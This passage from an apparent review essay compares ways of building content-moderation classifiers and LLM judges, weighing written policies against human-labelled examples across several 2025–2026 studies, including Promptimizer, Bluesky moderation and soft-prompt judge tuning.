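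Three of the same researchers, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, built a system along these lines, described in *Promptimizer* (2025). The user writes a short description and labels 20 comments. To find comments worth labelling, the software has a language model classify each one five times and prioritises those that get inconsistent answers, which is uncertainty sampling applied to a prompt. The model then revises the description and adds criteria for what to catch and what to leave alone.

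When the filter makes mistakes, the model groups them by likely cause and proposes changes to one criterion at a time. The user can explain a mistake, review a group of similar ones or edit the prompt directly. The user also decides which changes to accept. The prompt stays readable, so when a label leads to a written criterion, the user can check it.

In a lab study, 16 people compared this process with fully automatic revision. All 16 preferred to be involved, although they found it fairly demanding. The resulting filters performed about equally well. The reported F1 scores are 0.756 with the user's involvement and 0.749 without, but these can't be right, because F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, and those averages were about 0.66 and 0.67. The accuracy and F1 columns seem to be swapped. If so, the F1 scores were 0.638 and 0.630.

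The study shows that a person can keep control of the wording without a measurable loss of accuracy. It doesn't show how much the labels contributed, because both versions started from the same 20 labels and nobody tested a filter based on the description alone. One participant changed some earlier labels while revising the filter, much as Mocha's users changed their definitions, but the automatic version kept optimising for the old labels.

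The researchers then had ten YouTube creators use a tool based on the same process for three weeks. The creators built 41 filters, including one for conspiracy theories on a channel about natural disasters. Filters that depended on a video's content worked poorly because the model received only the comments, and more labels would not have supplied the missing information.

### When a clearer policy is enough

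Google's ad-safety procedure also starts with a written description and then adds experts' labels. Language models have become much better at following such descriptions, so the labels may no longer be worth collecting.

Sometimes most of the improvement comes from better-worded instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people and 13 language models classified the same texts before and after the researchers clarified the instructions with better definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement between the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models agreed with people at between 0.54 and 0.64, without any training on labels.

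Clarification can also go wrong if no person is involved. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models score texts against written criteria. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria they had disagreed on most. On news summaries, the new criteria made the models agree more with one another, but no more with human experts. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, they had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. Like active learning, the procedure finds the uncertain cases, but it has a model settle them instead of a person. Han and Kim didn't test whether human labels on those cases would have helped, but agreement among the models was clearly no substitute for them.

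*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared a written policy with examples of past decisions, using posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with examples. Both did better than short definitions of the categories alone. The examples cost 2.7 times as much to run, because the model had to read them again for every decision.

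Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so catching one more or one fewer would change recall by almost 4 percentage points, and the two scores are effectively equal. The examples were also at a disadvantage because they came from Bluesky's own moderation, and the researchers judged about one in six of the posts it had flagged to be harmless.

The researchers' choice of examples strongly affected the results. Typical violations worked best, while the violations most similar to the post under review made models flag too many posts. This may be because the similar examples were all posts that Bluesky had flagged, and the harmless examples weren't chosen for similarity. For a harmless post about nudity in art, the model would then get similar examples labelled as violations but none labelled safe. Google's method avoids this problem by pairing similar ads that have opposite labels.

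### What labels add to a written policy

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), Mishra, Gupta and colleagues added labelled examples to a complete set of written definitions. For each political text, software retrieved the most similar texts that people had already labelled, whatever their category. With Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, F1 rose from 0.485 to 0.570 on policy positions in party manifestos and from 0.704 to 0.806 on reports of political violence in Pakistan. It fell from 0.652 to 0.639 on news about protests in the US. Random examples made the results worse on all three tasks.

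The gains required thousands of labelled texts to search through. Giving each text the most common label among its retrieved neighbours, without a language model choosing the label, recovered 75% of an older model's gain on manifestos and 93% of its gain on political violence. The labels seem to have helped more by showing how similar texts were labelled than by clarifying the definitions.

Far fewer labels can show a model where one grade ends and the next begins. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) combined all three methods in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* to grade how relevant documents are to a search. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the official grading guidelines and a few labelled documents for each search topic. Claude then wrote short programs, which are in effect detailed rules that people can read and edit. For a question about when the Salvation Army was founded, one program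 checked whether a sentence about its founding contained the year 1865 or 1878.

Agichtein and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for ordered grades. Without labels for the topic, the programs agreed with professional assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when grading the documents directly, on three of the seven document collections. With 16 labels per topic, the programs' agreement with the assessors was higher than that of Claude models given the same labels, or at most about 0.05 lower. The programs also did better than classifiers trained on the same labels on all seven collections, which suggests that the written guidelines added something beyond the labels.

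However, the 16 labelled documents were unusually well chosen. Agichtein and colleagues used the assessors' grades to pick a similar number of documents from each grade, which is possible only after the labelling is finished. They present the result as a measure of how much labels can help. A real project would have to label more documents to find examples of the rare grades.

### Using labels to adjust a model that acts as judge

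Companies increasingly use language models to rate the answers of other models, and human ratings can bring such a judge closer to people's standards. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, adapted a judge for a shopping chatbot. Three people had rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The team used 9,615 rated replies to train a soft prompt, which is 32 lists of numbers placed before the text in the model's input. Training changes only these numbers, not the model itself.

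Small open models agreed more with human raters when given a short written scale and the soft prompt than when given the full guidelines those raters had used. For Llama 3.1 on toxicity, alpha was −0.539 with the short scale alone, 0.644 with the full guidelines and about 0.75 with the short scale and soft prompt. The negative score was partly due to the model reversing the scale and treating 5 as the most toxic score. The full guidelines corrected most of that problem, so the labels' advantage over a good written policy was about 0.1. The team didn't combine the soft prompt with the full guidelines.

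A tuned model with 9 billion parameters also did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three qualities. The OpenAI models had only the short scale, though, and might have done as well with the full guidelines. Another drawback of the soft prompt for anyone who wants control is that nobody can read its 32 lists of numbers to find out what standard the model has learned.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites its criteria for judging security reports to match the standard human analysts apply. It infers that standard from the reports on which its verdicts differ from theirs. The analysts labelled reports from only four of the test environments, but the model applies the inferred standard in all of them. An analyst can read the new criteria and reject a wrong inference, which is impossible with a soft prompt.

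Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can perform better than models that classify content by reasoning from a written policy, according to OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends using a written policy when a harm is new or changing, or when there are too few examples to train a good classifier.

Changing the policy is harder when the model also has examples labelled under the old one. Mishra and colleagues swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" on the retrieved examples but left the written definitions correct. Llama's F1 fell from 0.806 to 0.430, barely above the 0.402 it scored with the swapped examples and no definitions. Newer models may follow definitions more closely, but a team that rewrites its policy should also relabel its examples.
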